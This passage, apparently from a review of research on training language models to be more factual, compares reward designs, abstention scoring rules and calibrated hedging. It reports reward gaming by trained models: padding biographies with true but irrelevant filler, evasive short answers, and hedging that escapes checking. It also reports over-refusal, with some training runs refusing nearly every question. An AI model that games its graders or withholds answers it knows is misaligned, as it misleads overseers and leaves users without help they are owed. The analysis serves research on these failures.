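| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
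| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and many more supported claims than the original, yet its win rate with the judge was the lowest. The researchers found that it padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. Giving detail ten times more weight brought back some of the padding.

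In this table, rewarding precision alone did not make answers much shorter, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that it does. The precision-only model made about 40 claims per answer, compared with 46 before, and more of them were supported. The extra 1 in the denominator may be the reason, since it favours longer answers when precision is equal. Supported claims per answer did fall, from 23.5 to 17.5, in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, when the model learned from its own most precise answers.

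The researchers measured these gains with automatic graders. They used a faster version of VeriScore in training and the original version for evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit VeriScore's weaknesses might still score well. They did not have people check the answers, citing the cost.

### Filler and vague statements

In one of the team's early experiments, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

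Amatya and colleagues, who retrained a model with this reward and call the method FactGRPO, found the same pattern. Their first run left out the relevance term, and it produced these answers to requests for biographies:

| Person requested | What the answer was mostly about | Precision term of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, a garden designer | How garden designers take climate and soil into account | 0.93 |
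| Shaolin, a humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen, an artist | Other Japanese artists of the period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | Kiri Te Kanawa, the soprano | 0.67 |

In most of these answers, the model admitted that it knew nothing about the person. If it had stopped there, a grader would have found no claims, and the precision term would have been 0/(0 + 1), or 0. Instead, it went on to talk about garden designers in general, which scored 0.93. The relevance term might have discouraged this, but the researchers gave it a weight that limits it to at most 0.1.

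This training rewards vague statements for a related reason. "Bush studied in Massachusetts" is at least as likely to be true as "Bush studied at Tufts", and a reference that mentions any of his universities there will support the first statement. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues) reports that a model trained on VeriScore drifted towards superficial, high-level descriptions that were accurate but trivial.

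*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that might counter this. A judge model checks whether the answer is relevant, what share of its claims are verifiable, and what share are faithful to the answering model's own reasoning, and the reward is the sum of these scores. A model would lose marks for calling Bush an inspiring figure, because that claim can't be verified. The claim that garden designers consider the soil is easy to verify, so the relevance check would have to catch it.

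### Rewarding only fully supported answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule for long answers, much like the one in FACTS Grounding. An answer scored 1 only if the reference supported every claim in it.

Under this rule, longer answers are more likely to fail. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a one-claim answer succeeds 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer 60% of the time. The researchers tried to offset this by subtracting up to 0.2 from answers with little information, but in this example the deduction is too small. A one-claim answer that loses the full 0.2 still scores 0.75 on average, which is more than a detailed answer with no deduction scores if it has six or more claims.

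The models learned to say less. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in the version that also had to summarise its reasoning for the grader. The last two columns come from multiplying the average number of claims by the share that graders judged correct.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share judged correct | Correct claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
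| LongFact (open questions on many topics) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where the original model got most things wrong, training removed about ten bad claims per answer without reducing the number of correct ones. On LongFact, where the original model was right nine times out of ten, training removed six correct claims along with two bad ones. A penalty this strict makes sense for a model that is usually wrong about a subject, but it removes many correct claims when the model is usually right.

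Even the biography result is fragile. The test asked for only 100 biographies, and the model refused to write roughly 30% of them, partly because the researchers also trained it to admit ignorance on short questions. A second version of Qwen3-4B, which didn't have to summarise its reasoning, made just 5.2 claims per biography. About 2.7 of those were correct, fewer than the original model got right.

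Wang and colleagues call the brief answers an "evasive strategy" and tried two more remedies. In one, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded whichever was more informative, ignoring accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers suspect the judge still chose the shorter answers because the original model's contained so many errors. The other remedy increased the model's reward for matching the original's number of claims. That made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the approaches on all three tests, probably because false claims counted towards the total as much as true ones.

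They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. This slightly improved accuracy per claim, but raised the share of error-free answers less.

### Penalising only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues also give each answer a single score, which is 0 if the grader finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. They call the method Binary RAR, for "retrieval-augmented reward". The grader, a larger Qwen model, compares the whole answer with passages from up to ten web pages. Under its instructions, information missing from the pages doesn't lower the score unless it conflicts with them, and omissions from the answer don't count as errors.

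Binary RAR is safer than the contradiction-only rule in the calculation above, which gave even a certainly false claim an average reward of 0.2. Under Binary RAR, an answer that says almost nothing already earns the maximum reward of 1, so adding a claim can never raise the reward. If the rest of an answer contradicts nothing, adding a certainly false claim lowers its chance of a reward by 40 percentage points when the reference is the general encyclopedia. For the obscure person, it lowers the chance by only 3 points, so training does much less to discourage the model from inventing things about people whom few sources cover.

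The reward itself doesn't encourage detail, so only the penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps answers from shrinking. In one experiment, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers when the researchers set the penalty's weight, *β*, to 0.001, but its answers stayed informative at 0.003. The right setting seems to vary between models, because the main run with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 used 0.001.

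That main run produced the following results. The support-based reward in the middle column is the share of claims that VeriScore marks as supported.

| Test | Original model | Support-based reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: claims "not supported" | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| WildHallucinations (varied, often obscure subjects): claims "not supported" | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| PopQA (short factual questions): wrong answers | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
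| GPQA (graduate-level science questions): wrong answers | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests): score from an AI judge | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims that disappeared were ones the evaluation had marked "not supported".

The number of lost claims that were false is unknown. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised contradictions in training but measured whether claims were supported. Their "hallucination rate" for long answers is the share of claims that a grader couldn't confirm from ten 100-word passages, so the lost claims may have included many true details.

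Surprisingly, training with a reward that did not penalise unsupported claims still removed many of them. One explanation is that the claims a model is least sure of are more likely both to be contradicted and to lack support, so a model that learned to drop doubtful claims would also make fewer unsupported ones. Checking a sample of the dropped claims against better references would show how many were worth keeping.

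The short questions give clearer evidence because they have known answers. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. Among the PopQA questions it attempted, the share it got right rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. For GPQA, it got 60.9% of the attempted questions right, up from 49.4%. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, but also some it would have got right. Its overall accuracy fell by a little under 15% at most, in relative terms. When the prompt required an answer, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

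### Is it better to penalise contradictions or missing support?

The gap on AlpacaEval, 53.9 against 42.2, looks like a strong argument for penalising contradictions instead of missing support. But the two training runs differed in several other ways:

- Binary RAR gives a whole answer 0 or 1, while the support-based reward can take any value in between.
- Its grader reads eight longer passages for the whole answer, while the other reads four shorter ones for each claim.
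- Training usually ran for 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the support-based run at 1,000 because the model was getting worse at other tasks.
- The support-based reward was simply the share of supported claims, with no relevance term.

The missing relevance term could explain much of the gap. In experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, models trained without that term also lost to the original model in the judge's comparisons, and adding the term fixed the problem.

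Further experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues separate these factors a little. In one, they kept the claim-by-claim scoring but counted the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, instead of the share it supported. The model learned to raise this score too, by adding correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Penalising only contradictions therefore isn't enough to prevent filler, because adding safe claims can raise any score based on a share of claims.

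Turning the support-based score into 0 or 1, with a cut-off at one half, also hurt general quality. Asking the Binary RAR grader for a rating from 0 to 10 did too, because the model learned which styles the grader scored highly. The researchers conclude that Binary RAR works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. Their experiments fit that explanation, but they didn't run the most direct test, which would use a reward like Wang and colleagues' in the same set-up, given only when every claim is supported.

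### Attempts to repeat the gains

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained five models with both rewards, this time including the detail and relevance terms in the support-based one. Factual precision, averaged over five sets of questions, hardly changed:

| Model | Original | Support-based reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
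| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

When Luo and colleagues tested Binary RAR on biographies, it lowered Qwen3-8B's precision from 30.7% to 29.6%. Chen, Asai and colleagues had more than doubled precision with the same model, though they used different training questions and a different grader. Luo and colleagues used the two rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to get the best results from them. Still, the two rewards performed nearly equally, which suggests that the choice between penalising contradictions and penalising missing support matters less than the original comparison implied.

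Both rewards made the Llama models more informative. Llama-3.1-8B's recall, measured against a target number of supported claims, rose from 67.7% to about 81% with either reward. This is odd for Binary RAR, which gives no credit for supported claims. The extra training the Llama models needed to reason before answering may have contributed to the increase.

Luo and colleagues train the model with supervised examples instead of a reward. The model learns to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to leave the unreliable steps out of its answer. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8% and its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%, so it too became more accurate partly by leaving more out.

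They justify the marking with a simple rule. If stating something true gains *u₁* and stating something false loses *u₂*, the model should state it when its probability of being true is at least

*u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)*

The training labels, however, come from VeriScore, which measures the share of claims in a step that are supported, not the share that are true. If coverage is 0.6, meaning that 60% of true claims can be supported, a step whose claims are all true would score only 0.6 on average. Cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in the paper's tests. If coverage was about 0.6, a cut-off of 0.4 amounts to requiring about two thirds of the claims to be true. For a subject with very low coverage, the same cut-off would mark nearly every step as unreliable.

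The broadest test so far is that of Amatya and colleagues, who in October 2026 published a reproduction of five methods:

- FLAME ranks pairs of answers by factual precision and trains the model to prefer the more precise one.
- FactAlign labels whole answers as desirable or undesirable by their F1 score, and also labels individual sentences.
- KnowRL rewards correct answers and refusals on short questions, and checks the facts in the model's reasoning.
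- FactGRPO is the reward with terms for precision, detail and relevance.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, puts that estimate in the prompt, and adjusts the reward to match.

They trained the same Llama model with each method and compared the results. These are the figures for biographies:

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, counting only relevant supported claims |
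|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

None of the methods reliably beat the original model. FAITH had the highest precision only because it answered in about three words. FactGRPO's F1 score was slightly higher once irrelevant claims were removed (0.342 against 0.325). This difference was statistically significant, but not when the researchers used a different target number of claims.

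This is weaker evidence against the methods than it sounds. The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. In the original set-up, the run achieved very roughly a tenth of the published improvement, so a full run might have done much better. FAITH's reinforcement learning used only about a tenth of the available prompts. The researchers trained each method once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

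FactAlign's released model did better than the retrained one. On 190 LongFact questions, it made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from, but "not supported" claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The gain is modest, but it shows that training on support doesn't have to make answers shorter.

Despite the examples of garden designers and temples, this run gives little sign that training made the filler problem worse. With every method except FAITH, about two fifths of the long answers contained supported but irrelevant claims. The original model had the problem too. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by about 7 points and FactGRPO's by 4. On a set of general factual requests, the drop was 13 points for the original model and 15 for FactGRPO. FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims, so a longer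 run might well have produced more of them.

KnowRL shows how a reward can push a model towards refusing to answer. A correct answer scores 2, a wrong one scores −1, and a refusal scores 1. An answer with a probability *p* of being right scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. Several of the team's training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. A run that followed the published recipe, with a supervised stage first and a lower learning rate, kept refusals at about 0.2%.

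The released KnowRL model, however, refused to answer 93% of 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, reproducing the published gain, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The reward doesn't always cause short answers or lower accuracy. FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3 during supervised training on short quiz answers, and reinforcement learning didn't change that. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, but it had already fallen to 23.6% before the rewards were introduced.

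In a larger reproduction with a 70-billion-parameter model, FLAME scored 54.2% on biographies, compared with 51.6% for ordinary preference training. But a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary model's only 37.7% of the time, whereas the original paper reported 51.2%. The team reproducing it had to replace some unreleased components and used a newer judge, so they couldn't establish why the results differed.

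The results for some methods depended on the evidence used for checking. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the original model's.

Two of the researchers also read the web evidence for a sample of 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted as supported, but only 65% of its rejections. The evidence did support the other 35% of rejected claims. A reward built on these labels will sometimes penalise a model for a claim that is both true and supported, which has the same effect as lower coverage. If such mistakes reduced the share of true claims that the grader confirms from 60% to 45%, even a claim the model was certain of would lose 0.1 on average under the support-only rule from the start of this section. The model would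 then score best by saying nothing.

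## Do penalties make models refuse or hedge too much?

Penalties can make a model refuse almost everything, as KnowRL's did, but the leading models of late 2026 mostly refuse too little. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right on a hard test of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It answered partially or declined to answer on the other 41%.

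A model that loses marks for errors can refuse to answer, or hedge by adding "may" or "possibly" to a claim. Both help the reader when the model is unsure, but waste the reader's time when it isn't. Whether a penalty produces useful or excessive caution depends on its size and on how the grader scores cautious answers.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has to name Vannevar Bush's university and gives Yale a 10% chance. Answering "Yale" scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

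They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy score, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, argue that developers choose models and training methods by such scores. A method that trains a model to answer "I don't know" then appears to make the model worse.

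"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that extra tests for hallucination are unlikely to help much, because better-known tests outweigh them. Of the ten popular tests it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate answers out of ten. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance would probably score 3 or 4, and a fair answer with some factual errors 5 or 6.

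The pressure to guess begins before anyone grades a model's answers. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, but some facts follow no pattern it could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but accuracy scores reward it for answering.

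### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence above which the developer wants an answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores on average

*p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)*

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives 2 by mistake.) An answer that is 90% likely to be right then earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75% it earns exactly nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. The guess about Yale would lose 2.6.

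A developer can get the same effect by giving credit for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Several other rules imply a value of *t*. The old American SAT exam deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which puts *t* at 0.2, the success rate of a blind guess. KnowRL's rewards put *t* at two thirds, and the newspaper editor in the earlier example had a *t* of 0.95. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer, so its *t* is 1.

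No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't apply the right confidence threshold, *t*, if the test doesn't disclose its penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The instructions would state a 3-point penalty for errors when *t* is 0.75, and ask for a best guess when *t* is 0. The researchers want developers to add such instructions to existing tests, including programming tests, so that admitting doubt no longer lowers the scores people look at.

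When GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers counted, it nearly stopped abstaining. It got 21.8% of SimpleQA questions right and overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2%. It had scored lower before because it declined so many questions.

This experiment also tests whether GPT-5-mini had been declining the right questions. When it guessed more often, right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it chose to give. It was good at identifying questions it was likely to get wrong, but it still answered many that it should have declined under any *t* above one half.

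Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way of reducing errors on four more capable models. Each model answered a question twice, and if it judged the two answers inconsistent, it abstained. Their published scores imply these changes when the question didn't state a scoring rule:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Withheld answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | about 34% |
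| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | about 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | about 23% |

The method lowered every model's accuracy. With a 1-point penalty for each error (*t* = 0.5), it raised every model's score, because fewer than half of the withheld answers were right. At *t* = 0.25, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would have scored higher without it.

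Stating the penalty helped even without this method. With a 1-point penalty per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In almost every case the models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but they still answered too often. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The researchers also report that with an open rubric their method helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result therefore shows that a model can stop abstaining when the scoring rule makes abstaining pointless, not that abstaining has no downside.

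An open rubric also differs from normal use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, few people tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still misjudge how much an error matters to someone asking about a drug dose.

### Declining the right questions

An abstention is well chosen if the withheld answer would probably have been wrong. Researchers can test this by making the model answer anyway and measuring the share of withheld answers that are right. If that share is below *t*, the model was right to decline those questions. If it is close to the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, the model was little better than chance at picking which questions to decline.

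Truthfulness scores in early tests didn't distinguish correct answers from refusals. *TruthfulQA*, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100%. The researchers therefore scored informativeness separately. People were truthful on 94% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 87%. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, managed only 58% and 21%, so 37% of its answers were truthful but uninformative.

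*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests for the opposite failure, answering questions that a model should decline. Its 20 datasets include questions with no known answer, a false premise or a crucial detail missing. Larger models were hardly better at declining these, and extra training in reasoning made models about 24% worse on average. That training usually rewards only correct final answers, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

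*TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), changes the incentive during training by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts *t* at one half. Training favours answers that score above the average for the same question, so whether abstaining becomes more likely depends on how the model's other answers score. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions beat it and become more likely. If four answers are right, two are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.25, and the abstentions become less likely. The model therefore learns to decline the questions it usually gets wrong. If the reward treated abstentions and errors alike, all eight answers in the first case would score the same, and training would not favour abstaining.

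Across four sets of questions, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and raised the researchers' measure of truthfulness by 21.1%. On PopQA, Binary RAR also refused mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong, even though its *t* is 1. The published shares imply that it lost roughly one right answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided.

### How often current models abstain

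*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced the test on which GPT-6.2 Astra so often guessed. It asks questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and a model that declines every question gets 0. Only three of the models tested at launch scored above zero, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, and nearly all the others would have scored higher by declining every question.

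Models have improved greatly since then. The company revised the test in October 2026. The first two columns below are based on the results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except for Claude Fable 5.1, whose results are from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns show the score recalculated with larger penalties, assuming that each model would answer the same questions.

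| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score (error costs 1) | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same score, but Fable answers about nine questions in ten and gets roughly a quarter of those wrong, while Argon answers about half and gets one in 25 of those wrong. Fable is the best of the four models if there is no penalty for errors, Carbon if the penalty is 1 or 3 points, and Argon if it is 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025, preprint) argues that when a test doesn't state the threshold, no model can be best for everyone unless it is always right.

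*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Argon's predecessor, got 54% of the questions right on the original version of the test, with a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it got about 40% wrong. On the same version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 50% right and a rate of 15%, or about 8% wrong. Google's newer model therefore gave 4 points fewer right answers and 33 points fewer wrong ones. Its caution seems to remove mostly wrong answers, but Argon may know more than its predecessor, in which case it is withholding more right answers than the comparison suggests. The only way to find out would be to make it answer every question.

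The hallucination rate in these results is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. A model can have a low rate without getting many questions right. One that always declines to answer has a rate of 0%, and the lowest rate in September 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The rate can also rise while errors fall. If a model improves from 60 right and 20 wrong answers out of 100 to 75 right and 15 wrong, its rate rises from 50% to 60%. So GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra, doesn't by itself show that the newer model makes more mistakes.

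Some of the incentives have changed since Kalai and colleagues examined them. The Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If the hallucination component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets half the questions right and half of the rest wrong raises its expected score with one more guess only when that guess is more than two thirds likely to be right. But most of the index still consists of pass-or-fail tasks, which penalize a wrong attempt no more than admitting the task can't be done.

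### "May have been born in Lyon"

In a long answer, a model can hedge a claim instead of stating it outright or leaving it out. If it is unsure of a chemist's birthplace, it can write that she "may have been born in Lyon". Read literally, this means only that Lyon is possible, which is almost impossible to disprove. A model could avoid every penalty by hedging like this, and some graders would make this easier because their extractors skip hedged sentences.

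People usually take "may" to mean moderate confidence, perhaps 40%, and on this reading the sentence makes a real claim. Less than 1% of the French population lives in Lyon, so 40% is much higher than a reader could have guessed from knowing only that the chemist was French. One such sentence is hard to check, since a 40% chance is compatible with either outcome, but a hundred can easily be checked together because about 40 should be true. If only five are, the model uses "may" for wild guesses, and if 95 are, it hedges claims it should state with confidence.

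Hedging lets a model avoid being checked if the grader ignores hedged claims or gives them full marks whether or not they are true. If the grader holds the model to the confidence it expresses, a hedged claim is still checked, but as a weaker claim.

### Scoring stated confidence

Weather forecasters solved a version of this problem long ago. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. If the real probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

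*p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²*

The first term on the right doesn't depend on *f*, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the honest probability gives the best expected score. Many natural rules aren't proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between *f* and *o*, a forecaster who thought rain 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

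Under the Brier score, a model that is 40% sure the chemist was born in Lyon has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it writes that she "may" have been born there and readers take that as 40%. The expected penalty is 0.60 if it states flatly that she was born there, and 0.39 if it gives Lyon no more than the 1% that anyone could guess, so the hedge is the best choice. If the model is 95% sure, the expected penalty is 0.35 for "may" and 0.05 for the flat statement, so needless hedging raises the penalty.

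A model could still be vague all the time and right on average. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three parts, which show why this doesn't pay:

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*

Reliability and resolution both use claims grouped by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its share of true claims, and lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share of true claims and the overall share, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of true claims.

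Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. It has good information on 50 of them, and 45 of those are true. It has poor information on the other 50, and 15 of those are true. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, however the model words its claims.

| How the model words the claims | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stated as certain | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| All "about 60% likely" | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
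| The first 50 certain, the others "50% likely" | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |
| The first 50 "90% likely", the others "30% likely" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

A model that calls every claim 60% likely is perfectly calibrated if 60% of its claims are true. It still does worse than an overconfident model that tends to assign higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes is likewise accurate but doesn't help the reader decide which sentence to check.

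The Brier score has its own flaw when the model also chooses the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each, and be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would also be perfect. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues (2025), fixes this by training models with a reward that gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 0% confidence then earns nothing, while a right answer at 100% earns the full point.

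This reward is closely related to the *t*/(1 − *t*) rule. If we take the version that gives *t* points for abstaining and average it over every *t* from 0 to 1, a model with confidence *f* that answers whenever *f* is above *t* scores an average of 1 − (1 − *f*)²/2 when its answer is right and (1 − *f*²)/2 when it is wrong. These scores equal Damani and colleagues' reward divided by two, plus one half. When a model states its confidence honestly, all users can therefore tell whether it would have answered at their own threshold.

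Under this average, right answers score between 0.5 and 1, and wrong ones between 0 and 0.5. The Decision Score, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted in November for models that choose between options, has the same ranges on a scale of 100. Whether it rewards honesty depends on how the score changes with confidence within each range. With the squares above, a model would do best by reporting its actual confidence. If the score instead rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones in a straight line with confidence, a model that was 60% sure would do best by claiming to be certain.

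All of this assumes that the grader can tell which claims are true. If it counts a claim as correct only when a reference supports it, a model no longer gets the best score by stating its actual confidence. The general encyclopedia in the earlier example confirms 60% of true claims, so a model that is 95% confident in a claim would score best by stating 57% (0.95 × 0.6). For the obscure person, where coverage was 5%, it would score best by stating about 5%. Training on these scores would teach the model to hedge most about the people the references cover least, however accurate its claims about them were.

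### Calibrated wording in long answers

A long answer contains many claims and rarely states a probability for any of them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, by Band, Li and colleagues (2024), scores what a reader could conclude from the answer instead of scoring each claim. The model writes a few paragraphs on a topic, a simulated reader uses them to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and a proper scoring rule turns those probabilities into the model's reward.

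Suppose the related question is where the chemist was born. If the paragraphs present Lyon as certain, the reader will put nearly all the probability there, and the model scores very badly when the answer is Marseille. If they describe her birthplace as uncertain and name no city, the reader has to spread the probability over all of France, and the model scores badly too. It scores best by naming Lyon with the right amount of doubt. Adding safe remarks about French chemistry doesn't improve the score, because they don't help the reader answer the question.

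The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", then trained it with this reward. Readers made better-calibrated forecasts from its answers than from those of models trained only to be factual, and accuracy was about the same. Results were similar when people replaced the simulated reader, and the improvement carried over to biographies, which weren't part of the training. But the method depends on the questions, because the reward doesn't encourage care about details they don't cover.

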